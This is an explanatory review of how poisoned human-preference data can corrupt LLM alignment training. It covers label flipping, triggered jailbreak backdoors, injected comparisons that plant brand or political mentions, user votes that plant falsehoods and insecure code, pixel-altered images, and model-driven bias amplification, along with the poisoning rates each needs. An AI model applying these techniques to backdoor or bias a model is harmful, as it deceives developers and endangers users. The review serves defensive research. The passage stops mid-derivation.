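# Targeted manipulation of strongly held preferences in alignment training data

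## How do human comparisons shape a model, and what is a strongly held preference?

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to answer helpfully and to refuse when it should. Much of this second stage, known as alignment training, relies on human comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two possible responses and marks the better one. The model trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of these comparisons and comes to favour the kind of response that people marked.

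Some of those labels could come from people who want to steer the model, and they have to decide which labels to falsify. Annotators disagree on many comparisons, but nearly all of them agree on some, for instance that a model should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. These near-unanimous comparisons could be the safest part of the data or the most exploitable. One false label among a hundred honest ones would be outvoted, which suggests they are safe. But *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) showed that in the most widely used model of preferences, a small change to a near-unanimous preference can greatly change the predictions for other pairs of responses. Whether these comparisons are safe depends on how training turns a label into behaviour and on what "strongly held" means, since the phrase has two meanings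 that often don't apply to the same preference.

### From a label to a model

Take a single comparison: a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that the annotator preferred and a response $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. To learn from it, a developer needs a rule that connects verdicts to scores. The usual rule is older than computing. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, and for most of its life statisticians used it to rank players and teams. Each response gets a score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second is

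$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Only the difference between the two scores, called the margin, matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Solving the formula for the margin gives the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the agreement rate, the share of labels on the pair that favour one response.

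| Agreement rate | Odds | Margin that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 100% | no dissent | infinite |

Every tenfold increase in the odds adds about 2.30 to the margin, which has no upper limit. When players are scored from match results, a player who beats every opponent gets an infinite estimated score, because a higher score always fits the results a little better. The best-fitting scores are finite exactly when, however the players are divided into two groups, somebody in each group has beaten somebody in the other. Lester Ford proved this in 1957, and the survey by Fang and colleagues gives the condition. A penalty on large scores also keeps the scores finite.

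For language models the scores come from a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard recipe. The developer adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise the logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

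This loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.01 at a margin of 4.60 in the right direction, and 4.61 at a margin of 4.60 in the wrong direction. A model therefore lowers its loss very little by becoming more confident in a label it already predicts well, but its loss is high when it is confident in the opposite label.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second step then trains the language model, written $\pi$, to produce responses that score well:

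$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term penalizes the language model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the language model as it stood before this step. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one, and beta sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

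Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the objective above, in which the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. For two responses to the same prompt the rescaling cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

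Read backwards, this equation expresses the margin through the language model's own probabilities. Putting that expression into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $m$ is DPO's margin, so a language model trained with DPO has margins too, even though nobody fitted a reward model.

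The equation for the ratio also shows how far behaviour can depart from the annotators' vote. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either response and 99% of labels favour the first. With beta at 1, the optimal model gives the first response 99 times for each time it gives the second. With beta at 0.1, the odds rise to 99 to the tenth power, about $10^{20}$ to 1. Actual training stops well short of that optimum, but a small beta still pushes the model towards giving the majority's choice almost every time.

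### Agreement among people, margin in a model

A preference is strongly held in the first sense when its agreement rate is near 0 or 1, and in the second when a trained model gives it a large margin. The table above treats the two senses as interchangeable, and for ranking players they nearly are, because each player has their own score and plays many matches. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this use of the Bradley-Terry formula with its use in reward modelling. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ labels.

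With one label per pair, the observed agreement rate is always 0% or 100%, and the true rate is unobservable. A single label favouring refusal could come from a population that agrees 99 to 1 or from one that splits 55 to 45. Reward modelling still works because the model computes scores from features of the text rather than fitting each score separately, so a response gets a high score if it resembles responses that won in other comparisons. The score margin on any one pair is therefore mostly an inference from other pairs, and it can be large even where people would disagree or modest where they would agree.

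It is also unclear what the agreement rate would measure. Sun and colleagues spell out one reading, in which each annotator's verdict is fixed, annotators differ in their personal biases, and the rate is the share of the population that prefers a given response. They note that the same formula follows if each person's judgement is itself random, so that one person might answer differently on another day. Single labels cannot distinguish between these two readings. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a stronger result by Qin and colleagues, that when annotators differ in their preferences, pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix of preferences and only rankings of three or more responses can.

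In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the two senses directly. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two datasets with several labels per pair, and tested them on 500 held-out examples from each. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority votes gave the preferred response an average probability of 0.79 when no annotator had rejected the majority's choice. That corresponds to a margin of about 1.3, far below what unanimity would imply. The average was still 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Pairs on which annotators openly disagreed got score differences much like those of agreed pairs. Training on every individual label lowered the averages to 0.67 for agreed preferences and 0.58 for ties, but the model still did not distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. These models were small, and four labels per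 pair is a coarse measure of consensus, though a 27-billion-parameter reward model also averaged 0.76 on ties, against 0.84 on agreed preferences.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin between two responses' scores. The margin is therefore near zero both when everybody finds the responses about equally good and when the responses split people into opposed camps.

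An attacker needs a trained model to pick targets by margin, but picking them by agreement requires repeated labels instead. The two methods could select quite different targets, so an experimental result about one kind of target does not automatically apply to the other.

### Which datasets record agreement or strength

Most of the well-known public data cannot support the first sense. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons and the PRISM dataset has 27,172, both with one annotator per prompt. The exceptions are recent, and they vary in what each person records. Three are from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest. DICES, a set of chatbot conversations presented in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor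 and colleagues, 2023), has the largest panels, but it contains safety ratings instead of comparisons.

| Dataset | Size | People per item | What each person records |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | about 10,000 pairs | 4 | preferred response or tie; slightly or significantly better |
| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 pairs | 3 to 5 | a score from 1 to 5 for each response |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 pairs | 3 to 5 | direction and strength of preference |
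| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | 3 to 5 | direction and strength, from −3 to 3 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | the best of four responses |
| DICES | 350 and 990 conversations | 123 and about 70 | safety ratings, no comparison |

Three to five labels are weak evidence that nearly everyone shares a preference. If only 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will still all choose it about half the time. Distinguishing 99% agreement from 90% takes roughly a hundred labels.

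Data cleaning also makes it harder to tell how much annotators agreed. Wang and colleagues keep the three labels that agree most with one another and drop the pair if even those lie more than two grades apart. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the same kind of filtering raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, from 0.489 to 0.843. Much of the consensus in the published data therefore comes from the filter. Wang and colleagues also removed unsafe prompts, where one would most expect annotators to favor refusal almost unanimously. The release by Zhang and colleagues is more useful for research on agreement because it includes the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

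A grade such as "significantly better" is a separate measure, which records how strongly a single annotator feels. Grades can still affect the model's margins, and Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare ways of using them in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Llama 2's developers experimented with subtracting a fixed amount from the margin inside the loss, from 3 for the strongest grade to 0 for the weakest, which pushes the model to separate strongly graded pairs further. HelpSteer2's developers multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the grade. A third method converts each grade into an invented agreement rate, such as 0.95 for the top grade and 0.65 for the bottom one. One annotator's top grade then sets a target margin of 2.94, as if 95 people in 100 had agreed. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these numbers by hand, with no account of how people assign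 grades.

### What an attacker can change, and why

Suppose a user asks how to make a dangerous substance. Response A is a refusal, and response B gives the instructions. Of 100 annotators, 99 prefer A, an agreement rate of 99%. A model that fits these labels exactly gives A a margin of 4.60 over B.

This example is idealised. The nearest real data are the 350 DICES conversations, each with 104 raters after Aroyo and colleagues removed careless ones, but those raters judged safety rather than comparing responses. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators often disagree about refusals in real comparisons, unlike in this example. In a dataset with one label per pair, the same consensus would appear as 99 labels for refusal across 100 different dangerous requests.

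A flip reverses the label of an existing comparison and leaves the prompt and responses unchanged. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider this the most realistic threat because a malicious annotator controls only the label. The effect of a flip depends on how many labels the pair has. If the pair has only one label, one flip reverses the recorded preference. In the example with 100 labels, one flip lowers the agreement rate from 99% to 98%, and the attacker needs 50 flips to put B ahead.

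Softening lowers the rate without reversing the majority. An attacker can do this by flipping some of the repeated labels for a pair, so flipping one record also softens the pair. The attacker can also replace a firm label with a tie, which pulls the margin towards zero. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a format that represents a tie as 0.5, between the firm labels 0 and 1. Injection goes further because the attacker adds new comparisons, and so chooses the prompts and responses as well as the labels.

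An attacker's simplest aim is to reverse a preference, so that the model scores answering above refusing. A more modest aim is to weaken it. An attacker might also leave the order of A and B unchanged but alter how the model scores other responses, such as a response C that gives half the instructions and was never compared with a refusal. Wu and colleagues study this broader kind of aim, in which an attacker tries to promote or demote a chosen set of targets against whatever alternatives the model later scores, for example to demote useful information about vaccines. They add that preferences have no correct answer to check against, so an odd label may be an attack or just an unusual opinion.

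The last aim is a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger the attacker chose. A model with a backdoor can rank A above B on every ordinary prompt, so a test of the pair without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor.

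## Who can alter preference data, and what has poisoning done to RLHF and DPO?

How much of a comparison an attacker can change depends on their position in the process. An annotator comparing responses to a request for a dangerous substance can mark the instructions as better than the refusal. Someone who publishes a dataset can write the request, both responses and the label. Researchers have tested attacks from five positions, including one in which nobody falsifies a label.

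### Five points of access

| Position | Prompt | Responses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired annotator | sometimes | no | yes |
| Training platform | yes | yes | yes |
| User whose ratings the developer reuses | yes | only by steering the model | yes |
| Publisher of an open dataset | yes | yes | yes |
| The model in training | no | yes | no |

Some annotators write prompts as well as label responses. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, modelled their attacker on the annotators who produced Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, who each wrote prompts and ranked the two responses a model gave to each one. Splitting those jobs between two people would make the attack harder. Rando and Tramèr note that Anthropic did not try this because single annotators had given good results.

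Developers use training platforms to run RLHF without writing the software themselves. TRL, an open-source library for this, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025, according to *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025). Whoever controls such a platform could change any field in the complete dataset after any checks on the annotators are over. The attacker in Entezami and Naseh's scenario flips only the labels of comparisons on a chosen topic, which a classifier hidden in the platform detects. A developer whose data include nothing on that topic gets a normal model.

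Ordinary users can alter preference data when a company retrains its model on their upvotes and downvotes. A user can type any prompt and vote on the reply, but can't write the reply. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied how far a user can get around that restriction by writing prompts that draw out the desired reply.

Publishers of open datasets have the most freedom to alter preference data, since developers often download it to save the cost of collecting their own. But publishers still have to get developers to choose their dataset. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider a publisher whose poisoned data also raise a model's score on a popular benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use the data.

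Finally, the model itself can influence preference data. Annotators usually compare responses written by the model about to be trained, so its habits determine what they can choose between. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) examined what happens when a model's better responses also carry an unwanted bias.

### A backdoor that passed the reward model more easily than RLHF

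Rando and Tramèr wanted to create a universal backdoor, one that would work for any harmful request. They randomly selected some of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, added a trigger to each selected prompt and reversed the label. Their reward models and language models were 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

A small amount of poisoned data was enough to corrupt the reward model. The clean 7-billion-parameter version scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. When 0.5% of the comparisons (212 records) were poisoned, that figure fell to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger, so the harmful response scored higher more often than not. With 10% poisoned, it fell to 27%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed near 74% throughout, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the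 poisoning.

Rando and Tramèr also compared the margin on each test pair with and without the trigger, and the correlation between the two became more negative as they added poison. The trigger tended to produce the strongest preference for the harmful response where the reward model had most confidently favoured the safe one, even though the attacker had poisoned none of these test pairs. The reward model seems to have learned something like "reverse the usual preference". If so, an attacker with a trigger could overturn strongly held preferences, meaning those with large margins, without seeking them out in the training data.

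Getting the backdoor into the language model took ten times as much poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr ran the second step of RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm most often used for it, and scored the replies to 224 test prompts with a clean reward model. The universal backdoor appeared only when they poisoned 5% of the data, roughly 2,100 comparisons. A second pass of PPO lowered the threshold to 3%, though the backdoor was weaker.

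This is partly because an annotator cannot write or label the responses that the language model tries during PPO. The corrupted reward model scores them, and the language model must happen to produce harmful replies before it can get a high score for them. More poisoned prompts give it more chances to do so. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates false labels because human annotators disagree so often. But reinforcement learning also made the backdoor universal. When they used supervised fine-tuning instead, training language models only to reproduce the preferred responses in the same poisoned data, the backdoor did not carry over to new topics.

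The 5% threshold depends on some assumptions that favour the attacker and others that don't. The same prompts were used for both steps of RLHF and nobody checked the labels, which helped the attack. But the responses came from Anthropic's old dataset instead of the models under attack, so the attacker could not adapt the prompts to those models.

### Injected comparisons and a separate reward model

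A publisher can also poison data without a trigger, so that the attack targets everyone who uses the model. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They added new comparisons to two public datasets: 3,500 (1%) to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which has 349,000 pairs drawn from Reddit votes, and 2,000 (4.6%) to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which has 44,000 pairs.

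Most of these records paired a reply that praised or criticised the target with a response that annotators had already rejected. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the replies, keeping them close to the originals that people had preferred. Other injected pairs taught the reward model to give lower scores to the sentiment the attacker didn't want. Many of the labels were arguably true, since a reward model trained on clean data scored the injected reply above the rejected one in 80% of cases on the Reddit data and 58% on HH-RLHF. An attacker who writes the responses can therefore advance an agenda using labels that most people would agree with.

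The poisoned reward model, a 3-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, generalized beyond its training examples. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested it on a kind of pair absent from its training data, in which the injected reply was compared with the original preferred reply. On HH-RLHF, the poisoned model scored the injected reply higher 88% of the time, compared with 22% for the clean model. On the Reddit data, the rate rose from 65% to 90%. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not change.

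For the language model, an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, they used best-of-N training instead of PPO. The model writes 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and the language model is trained on the selected responses. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset met their standard for success, which required the rate of desired mentions to rise and to reach at least 10% of replies. Favourable mentions were much easier to plant. For all six targets on HH-RLHF and four of the six on the Reddit data, the model praised the target in at least 95% of its replies to test prompts. No negative campaign came near that rate, and five combinations ended at about 3% or less. The paper acknowledges that praise in nearly every answer, relevant or not, would also be easy to notice.

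The injected replies entered training twice, through the reward model's comparisons and through the supervised fine-tuning that prepared the language model. To see what each route contributed, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's responses. It picked few responses with planted mentions in the early rounds, and picked them often only once most of the available responses contained one. They conclude that developers should take reward-model data and language-model data from different sources. The evidence is encouraging but indirect, because they never trained a language model on the clean reward model's choices.

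Across their runs, the attack succeeded whenever the language model, after supervised fine-tuning, already mentioned the target in the way the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its samples. It nearly always failed when the reward model scored the injected reply higher in fewer than 82.8% of test pairs. An attacker who could poison only the reward model would need a target that the language model already mentions fairly often, because best-of-N training can only amplify what the model sometimes writes.

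### How damage grows with the share of poison

Both of those early studies trained language models through a reward model. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) mostly used DPO in *PoisonBench*, which tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one attack, they changed 3% of HH-RLHF by adding a trigger to the prompt and having GPT-4o-mini work one target (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) into the preferred response. They measured how much more often the model mentioned that target when the trigger was present.

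Results varied widely between models. Averaged over the four names, mentions rose by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably safer. The average rise fell from 67 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 12 points in the 13-billion-parameter version, but in the Qwen 2.5 family it grew from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion.

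To find out how the share of poison matters, Fu and colleagues varied it from 0.01% to 5% on three models. They report that the logarithm of the mention rate $f$ rises in a straight line with the poisoned share $r$. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla the fitted line is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41.$$

Fu and colleagues' formula gives a mention rate of 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% when the poisoned share is 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%, since each extra percentage point multiplies the rate by about four. At a share of 0.1% the rate would be about 0.07%, a change nobody would notice. For small shares, the formula therefore contradicts their inference that even minimal poisoning can substantially change a model. The formula also can't hold everywhere, because for the same model and the name Trump, the fitted line passes 100% before the share reaches 3%. The size of the dataset stayed fixed, so these curves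 can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of poisoned records.

Fu and colleagues' other attack was closer to the example of the dangerous request because it reversed existing preference labels. It used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which responses are scored separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. They poisoned 5% of the comparisons by adding a trigger and flipping the label so that the response scoring lower on one of these qualities was marked as preferred. When the trigger was present, the models' helpfulness, as rated by an automatic scorer, fell by 21 to 58 points, while their honesty never fell by more than 12. Without the trigger, scores changed by less than 2 points in most cases.

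For these flips, they prioritized pairs whose two responses were close in overall quality, because such flips are harder to spot. This is nearly the opposite of attacking strongly held preferences, yet the attack still reduced helpfulness considerably.

Triggers that never appeared in training also activated the backdoors. In another test, Fu and colleagues marked poisoned prompts with the year 2024 or 2025 and clean prompts with 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B then gave unhelpful answers to prompts dated 2026 and 2027 as well.

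A training platform can flip labels without any trigger, and Entezami and Naseh tested this on 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF. A classifier flagged a quarter of them as containing hate speech, and they flipped 25% to 100% of those, or 6% to 25% of all the data. In the worst case, the accuracy of a reward model built on DistilBERT, a small language model, fell from 65.7% to 59.1%. A GPT-2 reward model lost about three points. After PPO, the clean reward model generally gave lower scores to the corrupted language models' replies, and some shift was visible even at the lowest flip rate.

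This is weak evidence about current systems. The largest language model had 762 million parameters, the shift followed no consistent pattern across model sizes, and no humans judged the replies. The share of altered data was also far larger than a single annotator could manage, though a platform could easily alter that much.

### What users can do with prompts and votes

Hillel and colleagues gave their attacker the least access of any human attacker in these experiments. The attacker is a user who writes a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to produce a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false one when it appears. The user couldn't upvote a false statement the model never produced, and upvoting one it always produced would teach it little.

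The main tests trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 records, of which 10% came from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual responses marked good or bad rather than from pairs. The false claim concerned an invented animal. The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question the attacker hoped to influence.

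The same paper gives the clearest evidence of how much extra access helps an attacker. When Hillel and colleagues wrote the poisoned records directly, as a dataset publisher could, the model chose the planted falsehoods in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. When a user could only write prompts and vote on responses, the open-ended attack failed for invented animals and false financial news at the usual poisoning rates of up to 40% of 5,000 records. Its success rate reached 16% in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000. The attack worked better for insecure code, where the user's votes led the model to omit a standard security check in 60% of open-ended programming answers, probably because it could already write code with or without the check.

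Adding honest data did not help much. On multiple-choice questions about false financial news, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time when 100 poisoned records were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% with no poison. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share. They suggest that honest feedback on unrelated subjects does not counteract feedback that consistently pushes in one direction. If so, a percentage threshold such as Rando and Tramèr's 5% may overstate how much poisoned data an attacker needs in a very large dataset. But the evidence comes from forced choices between two answers, which were much easier to influence than free text.

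### Weak and strong results under DPO

Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO. The poisoned answer appeared in 11% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 51% to 65% with KTO, and in 5% of open-ended questions. These results don't support their description of the effect as comparable.

Wu, Hong and colleagues also got a weaker result from DPO. Their main experiments used supervised fine-tuning on Qwen and Gemma models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. With 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned, the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of held-out prompts in all 30 configurations, and benchmark scores rose each time. When they poisoned DPO data instead, benchmark scores still rose, but the backdoor worked on at most 30% of held-out prompts. They ran each of the main configurations only once, so the exact numbers could shift with another random seed.

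The models in the DPO test had learned the poisoned preferences, but their free-form output often didn't reflect them. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, relative to the reference model, so training can multiply that ratio many times while both responses remain unlikely. The model will then usually generate something else. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, directly raises the probability of the attacker's response.

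Some of the effects in PoisonBench were too large for DPO to be considered safe. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, achieved even higher success rates against DPO with every label correct. They attacked models that answer questions about images, in one case to make the model call a red traffic light green. The attacker contributes pictures of green lights, paired with the correct preference for "green" over "red", and alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. These changes are designed so that training on the pictures pushes the model towards answering "green" for red lights. The trained model then makes this mistake on ordinary photographs, without a trigger.

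On Qwen3-VL-2B, with 2% of the data poisoned, the model gave the attacker's answer for 98% of test images of red lights. With the same share poisoned, it identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden in 80% of cases, and with 5% poisoned, it called red cars blue in 67%. Random changes to the pixels had almost no effect. Jian and Yang also tried swapping the labels on pictures of the target, which succeeded in 99%, 84% and 64% of cases on the three tasks. The attack therefore worked about as well with correct labels, and a human reviewer would have found no false label to remove.

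Jian and Yang tested three other models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the smaller ones were not always easier to attack. Their attacker needs the exact weights the developer will start from, to calculate how each picture would change them. This is realistic when the developer starts from a public model. The tasks were also narrow, with answers of a word or two that the model had generated itself, so getting the model to prefer an answer through DPO was close to getting it to give that answer. This may be why the result looks so different from that of Wu, Hong and colleagues.

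### When the model supplies the bias

Hahm and colleagues also left the annotators' judgments unaltered, but changed which responses they saw. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained a common phrase, about half its responses were good and mentioned AI needlessly, while the rest were poor and didn't mention AI needlessly. The model then wrote four responses to each of 5,120 HH-RLHF prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst of each four formed a preference pair.

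In 41% of these comparisons, only the winning response mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the losing response did. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, and in matched pairs with similar content it usually chose the version without it. People who labelled responses under the same rules produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. They were choosing the better response, but their labels don't record why they chose it.

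Training with either PPO or DPO then raised the share of all responses that mentioned AI from 19% to nearly 100%. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses, with no further training of the language model, raised it from 20% to 60%. The same selection method amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Nike and self-preservation.

A separate reward model, which looked promising in Best-of-Venom, did not help here. Hahm and colleagues used four outside reward models, and all four scored the response without the word higher when the content was otherwise similar. Selecting responses with these models still increased mentions of the word, because the biased responses were of higher quality. The bias did not grow when biased and unbiased responses were about equally good, but a slight quality advantage for the biased ones was enough to raise it from 11% to 33%.

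A small amount of this data can also contaminate a clean dataset. Hahm and colleagues mixed comparisons with a biased winner and an unbiased loser into the original HH-RLHF data at shares of 0%, 3% and 5%, and the amplification appeared at 5%. Clean language models trained against the biased reward model also became more biased, though much less so: the rate rose from 10% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-3B. In all these experiments, the researchers had deliberately built a model whose quality and bias were correlated, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever produces one.

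### Why the percentages do not line up

The table separates attacks that change existing labels from those that add or rewrite material, and shows which attacks need a trigger when the model is in use.

| Experiment | What changes | Backdoor? | Training | Share altered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entezami and Naseh | flips on one topic | no | reward model, then PPO | 6–25% | reward-model accuracy 66% to 59% at worst |
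| Rando and Tramèr | flips, with trigger | yes | reward model only | 0.5% | accuracy with trigger 73% to 42.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | flips, with trigger | yes | reward model, then PPO | 5% | harmful replies on new topics |
| Fu and colleagues | flips, with trigger | yes | DPO | 5% | helpfulness down 21–58 points |
| Fu and colleagues | rewritten responses, with trigger | yes | DPO | 3% | mentions up 0.7–82 points |
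| Baumgärtner and colleagues | injection | no | reward model, then best-of-N | 1% or 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
| Hillel and colleagues | injection through votes | no | KTO | 10% | false choice 5% to 51–65% |
| Hillel and colleagues | injection through votes | no | DPO | 10% | false choice 11% |
| Wu, Hong and colleagues | poisoned published data | yes | DPO | 2–10% in the supervised tests | at most 30% success |
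| Jian and Yang | injection of altered images, labels correct | no | DPO | 2–5% | 67–98% success on Qwen3-VL-2B |
| Hahm and colleagues | the model's own responses, labels honest | in the main test | PPO or DPO | no labels | mentions 19% to about 100% |

The percentages in the second column from the right, such as 0.5%, 2% and 5%, don't establish a general threshold for danger because they are shares of different totals. Rando and Tramèr's figure is a share of the harmlessness data alone. In Best-of-Venom, the 1% of comparisons added to the Reddit data was accompanied by 5.1% of the examples for supervised fine-tuning. The number of records behind a percentage also varies, from 200 in the main tests of Hillel and colleagues to 3,500 in Best-of-Venom.

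The results also measure different things. On the same data, Rando and Tramèr needed ten times as much poisoned data to make a model give harmful replies as to make a reward model rank pairs wrongly. It is also easier to induce a model to choose a false statement from a list than to write it unprompted. The attacker's choice of trigger can decide the outcome even when the model, dataset, poisoned share and measure are fixed. Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers for the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B, each with 3% of the data poisoned, and the rise in mentions ranged from 5 to 97 percentage points.

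None of the main experiments recorded how strongly held the altered preferences were. HH-RLHF has only one label per comparison, so the agreement rate is unknown for every attack that used it. Anyone who had trained a clean reward model could have calculated margins, but only Rando and Tramèr used them to pick comparisons, in a side test. Baumgärtner and colleagues checked which response a clean reward model favoured in the injected pairs, but did not give the size of the margin. Jian and Yang ranked their altered images by expected influence on the target, but calculated this at the start of DPO, when the language model and the reference model are identical and every comparison has a margin of zero. Hahm and colleagues came closest to varying strength. They narrowed the difference in quality between biased and unbiased responses, and the bias increased less when the difference was small.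 But the strong preferences were honest and the training followed them, so the result does not show what an attacker would gain by reversing them.

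## Why do Bradley-Terry predictions become sensitive near unanimity?

The poisoning experiments don't show whether an attacker gains anything by choosing strongly held preferences. The main reason to suspect so is a mathematical result from Xu and Kankanhalli, who found no upper limit on how sensitive one prediction can become to another as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

The analysis needs three options, $i$, $k$ and $j$. In the example of the dangerous request, let $i$ be the refusal, $k$ the full instructions and $j$ the partial response, which gives half of the instructions. Annotators compared the full instructions with each of the other two options, but nobody compared the refusal with the partial response. Suppose 99% of people prefer the refusal to the full instructions, so $p_{ik}=0.99$, only 2% prefer the full instructions to the partial response, so $p_{kj}=0.02$, and the model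 reproduces both rates exactly. The model then uses these rates to predict $p_{ij}$, the share of people who would prefer the refusal to the partial response.

### How the model fills in the missing comparison

Each option has one score, so the margin of $i$ over $j$ is the margin of $i$ over $k$ plus the margin of $k$ over $j$. In the Bradley-Terry model a margin is a log-odds, which gives

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \log\frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}} + \log\frac{p_{kj}}{1-p_{kj}}.$$

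Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. Solving for the inferred probability gives

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{ik}\,p_{kj}}{p_{ik}\,p_{kj} + (1-p_{ik})(1-p_{kj})}.$$

In the example, the two margins are 4.60 and −3.89. They sum to 0.70, so the model predicts that 67% of people would prefer the refusal to the half instructions.

To see how this prediction responds to a change in $p_{ik}$, hold $p_{kj}$ fixed and differentiate. By the quotient rule, the denominator gets squared and most terms in the numerator cancel:

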